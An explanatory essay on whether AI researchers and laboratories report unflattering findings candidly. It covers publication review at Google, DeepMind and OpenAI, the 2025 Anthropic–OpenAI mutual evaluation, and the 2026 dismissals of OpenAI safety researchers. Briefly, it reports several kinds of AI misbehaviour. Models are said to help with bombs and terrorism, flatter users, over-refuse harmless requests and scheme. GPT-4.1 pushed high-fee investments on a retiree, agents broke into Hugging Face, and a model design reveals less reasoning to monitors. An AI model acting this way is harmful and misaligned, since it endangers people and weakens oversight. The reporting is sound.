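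These ties give researchers a motive to go easy on one another, but they don't show how often researchers do. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled the resulting tensions in good faith. Some members of the field also criticise it openly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, "misguided". He attributed the enthusiasm to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The director of an established organisation probably has less to fear from saying this than someone applying for a first job.

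In 2025, a group of researchers warned that studies of "scheming" in AI systems could repeat the mistakes of scientists who thought they had taught language to apes. They pointed out that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, close-knit set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. Like Mahoney's reviewers, these authors might accept evidence for their view too easily. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

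Outsiders may notice problems that insiders miss. Researchers in language technology have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability avoid mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. An outside reviewer could have pointed them to the earlier work. But according to Transformer, safety researchers often avoid conferences because peer review takes months and they think they have little time.

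Critics can reduce the risk of losing a grant or a friend by remaining anonymous. In 2023 a group calling itself Omega published anonymous critiques of AI safety organisations on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the organisations replied. Anonymity also prevents readers from checking whether the critics are rivals, former employees or rejected applicants, so the critics cannot fully meet the duty to disclose their interests. This matters more when they report private conversations or describe someone's character than when they cite budgets or publications that anyone can look up.

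### Attempts to disagree on the merits

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out who is right. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the same forum, describes two people who design experiments and hold discussions in good faith to reach a shared belief. They agree on what would count as evidence before they know the result, so neither can later reject the method for giving an answer they dislike.

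The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. The organisers recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were experts on the subject, while the sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31.

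At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.10% and the worried group's was 25%. By the end, the estimates were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes in view to the project's arguments. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

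The participants had listened to each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed about more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by that year. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing very severe harm within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

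Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group gave such reasoning more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. If the two groups had reviewed each other's papers, they might have given low scores for reasons they sincerely considered scientific.

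Readers of the post argued about why the worried group relied more on theory. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past must rely on theory because there are fewer precedents to cite. Another agreed that this was probably why, but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. He added that safety researchers might be biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters, he said, would lose little by admitting a mistake.

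Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped to find the worried participants. The organisers nevertheless reported that most of the sceptics had barely changed their views, which was not an especially welcome result for a funder concerned about AI risk. The study was later published in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Large shifts in opinion would not have proved that the participants were candid, because people who want to look reasonable may state more moderate views without being persuaded.

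In November 2025, two groups who had published opposing essays tried a less formal approach. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen were the main contributors to *AI 2027*, which describes how AI could transform the world within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change, as happened with electricity. The two groups had already debated in public. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's side thanked Narayanan and Kapoor for the effort they had put into these debates but described the main disagreement as "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor used part of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to explain why a middle ground was hard to find.

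Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint statement by the two sides and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. It came out of a workshop in July 2025, where Carlini and an author from each side spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others, who revised it until it represented their views.

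They listed 11 points of agreement. They all thought AI systems might soon match or beat experts on most existing tests, yet still fail at ordinary tasks such as booking a flight. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, and they supported independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They also thought it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in AI in secret.

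The two groups still disagreed about the longer term. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* forecasters thought AI would probably match top human experts at virtually everything within a decade. They also disclosed that their median dates for this had moved from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035, and from 2031 to 2033. They published these later dates alongside their opponents, which gave readers a reason to doubt the forecasters' own best-known scenario.

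The statement shows that people with opposing views can describe their disagreement accurately and in public. It does not help readers decide who is right, because a prediction that both sides accept cannot favor one over the other. The authors said they were still working together on measurements that would distinguish their two views of the future.

Neither project had participants review one another's research. Roytburg and Miller recommend that conferences arrange such reviews by using mixed panels. They presented their study at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two fields together but, they observed, still tends to sort papers into separate tracks. A safety reviewer and an ethics reviewer on the same panel would at least be likely to look for different errors.

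Individuals can also help without waiting for a conference to change its rules. Bristow and colleagues encourage people to act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when they agree with the other side. They hope this will reassure colleagues who privately agree but think they are alone. The safety researcher could do this by praising her critic's study of hiring software. Colleagues who suspect her of disloyalty might think less of her, but outsiders who expect safety researchers to attack this critic would find her praise more convincing than her criticism.

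## Do laboratories publish unflattering findings about themselves and their rivals?

Safety researchers at universities can praise a critic's study whenever they like, but those at laboratories usually need their employer's permission to publish a paper about an AI model, whether it is the employer's own or a rival's.

### How publication review works

Publication review is an employer's internal process for approving, changing, delaying or blocking its researchers' papers. In 2020 Google required this review for every paper its staff wanted to submit elsewhere. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email in which Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers needed two weeks, that papers often needed changes, and that reviewers judged some unsuitable to submit. In *Google told its scientists to 'strike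 a positive tone' in AI research*, a 2020 Reuters story published by Business Recorder, eight current and former employees said the standard review looked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets.

Companies have good reasons for such checks. A laboratory that has spent heavily on a training method has no duty to hand it to competitors. A paper on how to make a model give dangerous advice could help attackers if it comes out before the developer has fixed the flaw. Colleagues may also catch mistakes, and Dean wrote that Google wanted its internal review to be as rigorous as a journal's.

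All these reasons apply equally to flattering and unflattering papers. If reviewers only want to protect trade secrets, a paper showing that a product is biased should pass as easily as one showing that it is fair. But a company can slant its publications by enforcing a sensible rule mainly on papers it dislikes. Mahoney's reviewers, similarly, pointed out an error more often when they disliked a paper's findings.

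Publication review can also mislead readers about whose judgement they are reading. If a manager softens a paper, it still appears under the researchers' names, so readers take all of it as the researchers' own assessment when part of it is the company's advocacy.

### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, was known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes a draft in which they warned that training such models used a great deal of energy and money, and that the training data were too vast to check for racist or abusive language. They also argued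 that the models drew effort away from other research and produced text convincing enough to fool people. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine used one of its own language models.

Gebru and Google agree that the company asked her to withdraw the paper, according to Fortune (2020). They disagree about how the company reached that decision. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, and that it was approved and submitted before the reviewers had finished. A team from several departments then decided that the paper fell below Google's standard. Dean said the paper ignored too much relevant work, including research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias.

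Gebru's email to colleagues, which Platformer also published, gives a different account. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she started writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. For two months the policy staff only asked her for updates. Then a senior manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. When she asked why, she learned that her manager could read her the reasons from a confidential document, without saying who wrote it.

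A letter from Google staff, summarised in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), supports much of Gebru's account. According to the letter, a subject expert and her manager had approved the paper in September, and the authors never received written comments or a chance to revise it, although the final version was not due for more than a month.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The expert and the manager could have approved the paper before the wider team looked at it, and Dean may have been right that the authors gave that team too little time. But late submission would only explain a late review, not why Google refused to let the authors fix the faults it had found.

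Dean's scientific objection has the same weakness. MIT Technology Review found that the draft had 128 references and did mention several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, though its authors considered them inadequate. They could have added any important studies they had missed, and Bender said she was open to suggestions. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held this paper to an unusual standard.

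Google chose withdrawal when a revision would have met its stated concerns. This doesn't prove that Google wanted to hide the risks, and Dean pointed out that the company had approved dozens of earlier papers by the same people. The dispute ended with Gebru's departure, which she called a dismissal and Google called a resignation. The paper came out at FAccT in 2021 with four named authors, down from six on the draft. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* said the paper should not really have upset anyone.

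Some outside researchers protested by refusing to review papers from Google. They withheld judgements rather than misreporting them, but they did so because of where the authors worked, which is hard to reconcile with universalism. The refusals also affected Google employees who had nothing to do with the decision, including some who had objected to it.

### Three papers before and after review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its standard review. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as facial analysis or categorising people by race, gender or politics. Google listed dozens of sensitive topics, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving cars and bias in its own services. Employees said the policy had begun in June. Reuters could not establish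 whether Gebru's paper had gone through the new review.

The story is unusually informative because reporters could compare the published papers with some drafts they had seen or heard about from people familiar with them.

| Subject of the paper | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that recommend content | Raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, and mentioned YouTube | Stated that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity, and mentioned no Google products |
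| Understanding a foreign language | Referred to mistakes by Google Translate | Stated that the authors used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they fixed inaccurate translations |
| Language models that repeat private or copyrighted text | Described how this could break copyright or European privacy law | Reported the technical finding without the legal risks |

The first paper is a clear case of shading. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but also not to hide the real challenges. Recommendation systems can promote both accurate information and disinformation, so the published sentence may well be true, but it gives readers nearly the opposite impression from the draft.

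The changes to the third paper are easier to defend. The authors were not writing as lawyers, and a company has reason to fear that its opponents will quote its staff in court. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, the paper still included the awkward finding that a model could reproduce a page of a Harry Potter novel. But readers would have learned more if the authors had been allowed to say that the law might be a problem and that they were not experts on it.

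Google declined to comment on the story. Dean had earlier defended its record, saying his researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, among over 1,000 projects. Three altered papers are few compared with 200, but nobody outside Google knows how many others it changed. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, said that blocking work for reasons unrelated to good peer review would amount to censorship.

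In February 2021 Google Research executives told staff that they were trying to regain trust. *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (BusinessLIVE, 2021) describes a recording of the meeting, in which they promised a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and said most papers would need no extra vetting. That would help researchers on uncontroversial subjects, but those most likely to produce unflattering findings would probably still face extra vetting.

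### Google DeepMind's delayed papers

Google merged its two main AI research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the merged laboratory had made it harder to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports allegations that DeepMind managers could hold some papers back for up to six months and block others entirely, including papers with sensitive details of Google's Gemini models and comparisons in which Gemini did badly. One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some reportedly left because of it. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

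When a laboratory delays publishing a new training technique for six months, it protects a commercial advantage, so the delay is only weak evidence of a lack of candour. Blocking publication of an unfavourable comparison is stronger evidence, because a competitor can run the same comparison and learns no secret from reading it.

The most surprising allegation is that DeepMind also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, its rival OpenAI's product, because it might look hostile. Simple self-interest would lead a laboratory to hide its own faults but publicise its rivals'. According to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind disputed the allegation, saying that it publishes security research under a policy of responsible disclosure, which gives the affected company time to fix a flaw first.

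A laboratory that expects retaliation has a reason not to publish a rival's flaws. Suppose it gains 2 units of good publicity by exposing a rival's flaw and loses 5 when the rival exposes one of its own. If each exposes the other, each ends up 3 units worse off than if both had kept quiet. They could both keep quiet without ever discussing it, since each can see what the other publishes and respond in kind. Their customers would then hear less about the faults of both products. This could explain the allegation, but so could a manager's ordinary wish to avoid a quarrel, and it isn't clear from the public accounts which it was.

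Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who later helped write the joint statement on *AI 2027*, described the same laboratory under his own name. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he explains that he left after seven years because its leaders had made it considerably harder to get papers approved. He wrote that he seemed from outside to publish freely, but had managed it only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules. He wanted scientific papers to be free of both publicity and "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

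Carlini praised his colleagues and immediate managers, and chose not to publish the details of his complaints, so outsiders cannot check them. His account shows why a well-known researcher's publications are a poor guide to what a laboratory allows. Someone with other job offers can risk pressing to publish findings that a junior colleague might give up on. Carlini moved to Anthropic, another leading laboratory, and admitted that it had given him assurances that other people might not get.

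A laboratory can also withhold findings about its own products by publishing them late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that more information was coming, but none had appeared a week later. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research product weeks after launch. Customers who adopted either product before its document appeared did so without the developer's safety findings.

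### OpenAI's policy and economic research

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's work on preparing for highly capable AI until he left in October 2024, after more than six years at the company. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he had found the limits on his published research increasingly restrictive. It also reports that he expected to be more persuasive outside the company, because people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype.

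Brundage left on friendly terms. He thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for comments on a draft of his announcement, and a spokesperson praised his plan to do independent research. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. He had little to gain by exaggerating a complaint about a company offering him help, which makes his account more credible, though he named no blocked paper.

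Two other episodes support the same conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI before co-writing *AI 2027*, described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish about the risks of advanced AI. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI considered rigorous debate about risk crucial. According to Meyer, Altman had also rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

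In December 2025 WIRED reported a similar dispute among OpenAI's economists. Tom Cunningham had left in September, and his parting message described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports anonymous insiders' claims that OpenAI had become wary of publishing on harms such as job losses and preferred positive results. One recent company report claimed that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* says that, according to WIRED's four sources, at least two members of the team had left over the issue. It paraphrases Cunningham as calling the team a "propaganda arm", which is harsher than the "advocacy arm" eWeek quoted.

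Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's concerns in an internal message. He did not think the company should avoid hard subjects, but he argued that it was more than a research institution because it had put AI into the world, and so it should take responsibility for outcomes and build solutions as well as publish. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, denied that OpenAI had suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

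Kwon's argument gives a company good reason to work on the problems its economists find, but much less reason to delay telling anyone else about them, since governments and workers might have solutions of their own. Friedlander's reply is about how much research OpenAI publishes, but the complaint was about which results it chooses to publish, and a team can publish more while still leaving out bad news. The evidence on Cunningham's side is also incomplete, because the public accounts of OpenAI's economics team identify no particular finding that the company suppressed, whereas the Reuters story on Google compared drafts with published papers.

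Some findings are also hard to classify as flattering or unflattering. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much office work. His warnings could frighten customers, but they also imply that the product is powerful, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Whether a laboratory publishes evidence that its model fails at its advertised tasks, or is less safe than a rival's, is a better test of its candour.

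### Results published against interest

Laboratories do publish some unflattering findings. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team released negative results on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. The team had invested heavily in them. It tested whether they helped detect harmful requests, found that a simpler method worked better, and announced that it would put less effort into the tools.

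The team gave up a favoured line of its own research, which takes some candour. But the result did Google little harm, because no product depended on sparse autoencoders, and researchers at Anthropic had done much to make them popular. The episode shows that a laboratory will let its staff report a failed method, but not that it would let them report that its main product is worse than a competitor's.

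Later that year Anthropic assessed its own models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low, but not negligible. That is a fairly comfortable conclusion for the company, but Anthropic made it easier to challenge by publishing two reviews alongside the report, one by other employees and one by METR, an outside evaluator.

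Staff at one laboratory occasionally praise another's candour. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, commended Google DeepMind in his AI research newsletter for being honest about how hard it is to make AI systems behave as intended (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 407*). He was praising a competitor, but for agreeing with something Anthropic had long argued.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

The most direct evidence on how laboratories judge their rivals comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each agreed to run its internal tests on the other's released models, and to relax some of the safety filters around its own models so that the tests could run. According to Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, the companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the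 chance of serious misunderstandings. Both companies published their reports on 27 August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor, a version of Claude that invented scenarios and held more than 1,000 long conversations with the models. A second copy of Claude scored the transcripts, almost always without information on which model it was judging. OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

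| Tester | What it tested | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping users to do harm | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped, usually after a simple request. o3 was about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4. |
| Anthropic | Flattering users | Every model except o3 had some trouble. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were especially likely to encourage delusions. |
| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 did this in about 4% of extreme test cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1%. |
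| OpenAI | Following the developer's instructions when a user contradicts them | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the others. |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training | The Claude models generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini. |
| OpenAI | Inventing facts | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions and were still often wrong when they answered. o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more. |
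| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse than without it. |

Each company reported that a competitor had beaten it at something, so neither was only trying to advertise itself. In its summary, Anthropic rated o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned overall as its own models. OpenAI reported that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions better than any others it tested.

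The two companies criticised each other gently. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help with buying nuclear materials, making bombs and planning terrorist attacks, and described the models as "more permissive than we would expect". OpenAI complimented Claude models on being aware of their own uncertainty, then said that refusing so often made them less useful. When OpenAI summarised what it had learned about its own models, it reduced the findings on terrorism and bombs to areas with "room for improvement" that matched its existing priorities.

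Mild adjectives do limited harm when a report also gives plenty of detail, as Anthropic's did. For example, it described GPT-4.1 recommending risky investments to a 68-year-old retired widow because they would bring in higher fees. Readers can judge that behavior for themselves, but those who read only the summary may get a more favorable impression of some models. The summary rated o4-mini about level with Anthropic's own models, while the section on the automated auditor grouped it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including helping with misuse. These statements could both be accurate, since the summary also covered other tests.

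The arrangement gave both companies reason to be tactful, since each was about to be judged by the other. Exchanging results early can prevent mistakes, but it also gives each company a chance to ask for softer language. By August OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was much better at resisting misuse, so Anthropic's harshest findings concerned models that OpenAI was already replacing.

Both companies acknowledged technical limits in the comparisons. OpenAI had developed some of its prompts by attacking particular models and then replayed them on Claude, which may have weaknesses that those prompts miss. Anthropic used Claude both to run the conversations and to score them, and it could not use tests that required access to a model's private reasoning. A third party running one set of tests on all six models would give a fairer ranking and help to show whether either company had chosen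 tests that suited its own models.

### Rivals' researchers criticise xAI

Staff at the same two laboratories had been much blunter a month earlier about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any account of the model's safety testing. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless".

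Barak said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Marks said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had problems with their release practices, but that they at least tested their models and documented the results. Both men therefore followed the norm, Barak by disclosing an interest and Marks by admitting faults on his own side. Their main charge, that xAI had not published a safety report, was also easy to check. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 the following month.

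Laboratories may be gentler with rivals who can criticise them in return, which would explain why the August reports were more polite. But the difference in tone may also reflect a difference in conduct, since xAI had published nothing, while OpenAI and Anthropic had given each other access to their models. Barak and Marks were also posting on social media as individuals, where people write more freely than in a company report. Google and OpenAI had been late with their own safety documents only a few months before, so a stricter test would be whether their employees criticised those delays as openly as they criticised xAI's.

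### Counting the missing papers

All these cases came to light because someone talked, so they cannot show how often laboratories suppress or soften findings. Medical researchers have measured the problem more systematically. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 earlier papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies funded by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

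Social media research is closer to AI. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues found in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) that about half of the studies in leading journals had authors with ties to the industry, such as past funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those ties were undisclosed. Studies with industry ties were less likely to examine the effects of platform design. If the researchers a company supports tend to study other questions, the literature can become more favorable to the company even if it never alters a result.

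Ties of this kind are common in AI. VentureBeat cited analyses from around 2020 which found that Google contributed more to AI research conferences than any other organisation, and had hired more professors from American universities between 2004 and 2018 than any other company. These figures measure Google's influence over the field, but not whether its researchers judge its products more favourably.

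Comparing published papers would not settle that question either. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 studies of its own models, and half turn out badly. It publishes 90% of the good results and 50% of the bad ones, so outsiders see 45 favourable papers and 25 unfavourable ones, or 64% favourable. They would see the same figure if the laboratory published everything and its models passed 64% of their tests, or if its staff chose slightly easier tests. Outsiders would need the 30 unpublished studies to know which explanation was correct.

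In medicine, researchers can sometimes find unpublished studies, because drug companies must send their trials to the American regulator even if they never publish them. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues used the regulator's files to trace 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and the companies published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and only three were published as the regulator saw them. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator considered only 51% positive.

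No regulator keeps a similar list of AI laboratories' studies. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues wrote that much of the research on whether models behave as intended takes place inside companies like theirs, which publish it late or not at all. Most of the unpublished work probably stays private because staff are busy or the results are already out of date. Former employees can reveal some of the rest, but they may have grievances, and some have signed agreements not to criticise the company.

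Even a full list of completed studies would leave out the ones nobody started. Under a 2020 policy, Google told researchers to consult lawyers and public relations staff before starting work on a sensitive topic. A researcher who expected months of argument could choose an easier subject before there was any draft to block.

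## What happens to laboratory staff who criticise openly?

A researcher whose employer blocks her paper can still criticise the company in a meeting or online, or resign and explain why. Until 2024, publicly explaining why she left OpenAI could cost a researcher a lot of money.

### Contracts that forbade criticism

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth.

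A confidentiality agreement protects specific information, but a non-disparagement clause covers opinions, even about published work. A former employee who thought one of OpenAI's public safety papers was weak could have lost her equity for saying so, but not for praising it. Readers who did not know about the contract would have taken her silence or praise at face value.

OpenAI soon announced that it would remove the clause and the threat to equity, and acknowledged that the terms were inappropriate, according to VCPOST's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024). Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat could still have kept people quiet, since they could not have known that OpenAI would not carry it out.

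On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat printed the full text. The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks, including by threatening people's equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
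- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of either company who gave his name worked at Google DeepMind. OpenAI had dropped its clause by then, but that mainly helped people who had left.

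Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details of what had gone wrong. They had said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, which is a reasonable excuse, but readers could not check their warning. The Hill's *Senators press OpenAI over safety concerns after whistleblower complaint* reports that whistleblowers filed a complaint the following month alleging that OpenAI had blocked staff from warning regulators, and that several senators asked Altman how the company treated employees who raised concerns.

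### Three dismissals in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had co-written a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

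That summer the three were pressing OpenAI to avoid new designs in which models would write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to agree to avoid such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one in August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised them to speak.

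Korbak was in contact with Greenblatt for a different reason. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let the outside evaluator METR conduct a limited inquiry, and made Korbak its technical contact. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak says they communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

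On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

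Each of them has described a different explanation from the company:

| Researcher | What they say OpenAI told them | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | It no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
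| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being The Information's source and said they had acted within OpenAI's norms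 at the time.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the investigation had also found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, agreed with the letter on monitoring, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. They declined to say more because they generally kept employment matters private.

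OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company later described a "pattern of misconduct", The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the executive's email was not itself the problem, but did not explain what the problem was.

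### What outsiders can and cannot establish

Both sides agree that the three had argued openly for more caution, that some of them used Signal, and that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. They disagree about whether the three mishandled sensitive information and whether that was the real reason they were dismissed. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information or any other reporter.

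Even if the researchers broke a rule, they could have lost their jobs because of their criticism. An employer can enforce a sensible rule selectively, as with publication review. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who handled information in the same way but had not criticised the company. Outsiders have seen neither that evidence nor the investigation's findings.

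Some of the evidence may no longer exist. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and they protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But they also destroy the record that could have shown whether he kept to his instructions.

Employers have legal and ethical reasons not to publish accusations against former staff, so OpenAI's reticence does not prove that its case is weak. Even thezvi, whose commentary mostly favours the researchers, acknowledges these reasons. But the company could have given each researcher a written explanation in private, and all three say it did not.

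OpenAI's 2024 dismissals do not settle the matter either. The company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner has claimed that the alleged leak was a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi warned that this was only his side. If Aschenbrenner is right, the 2026 researchers' account becomes more plausible, but outsiders have not seen OpenAI's full evidence in his case either.

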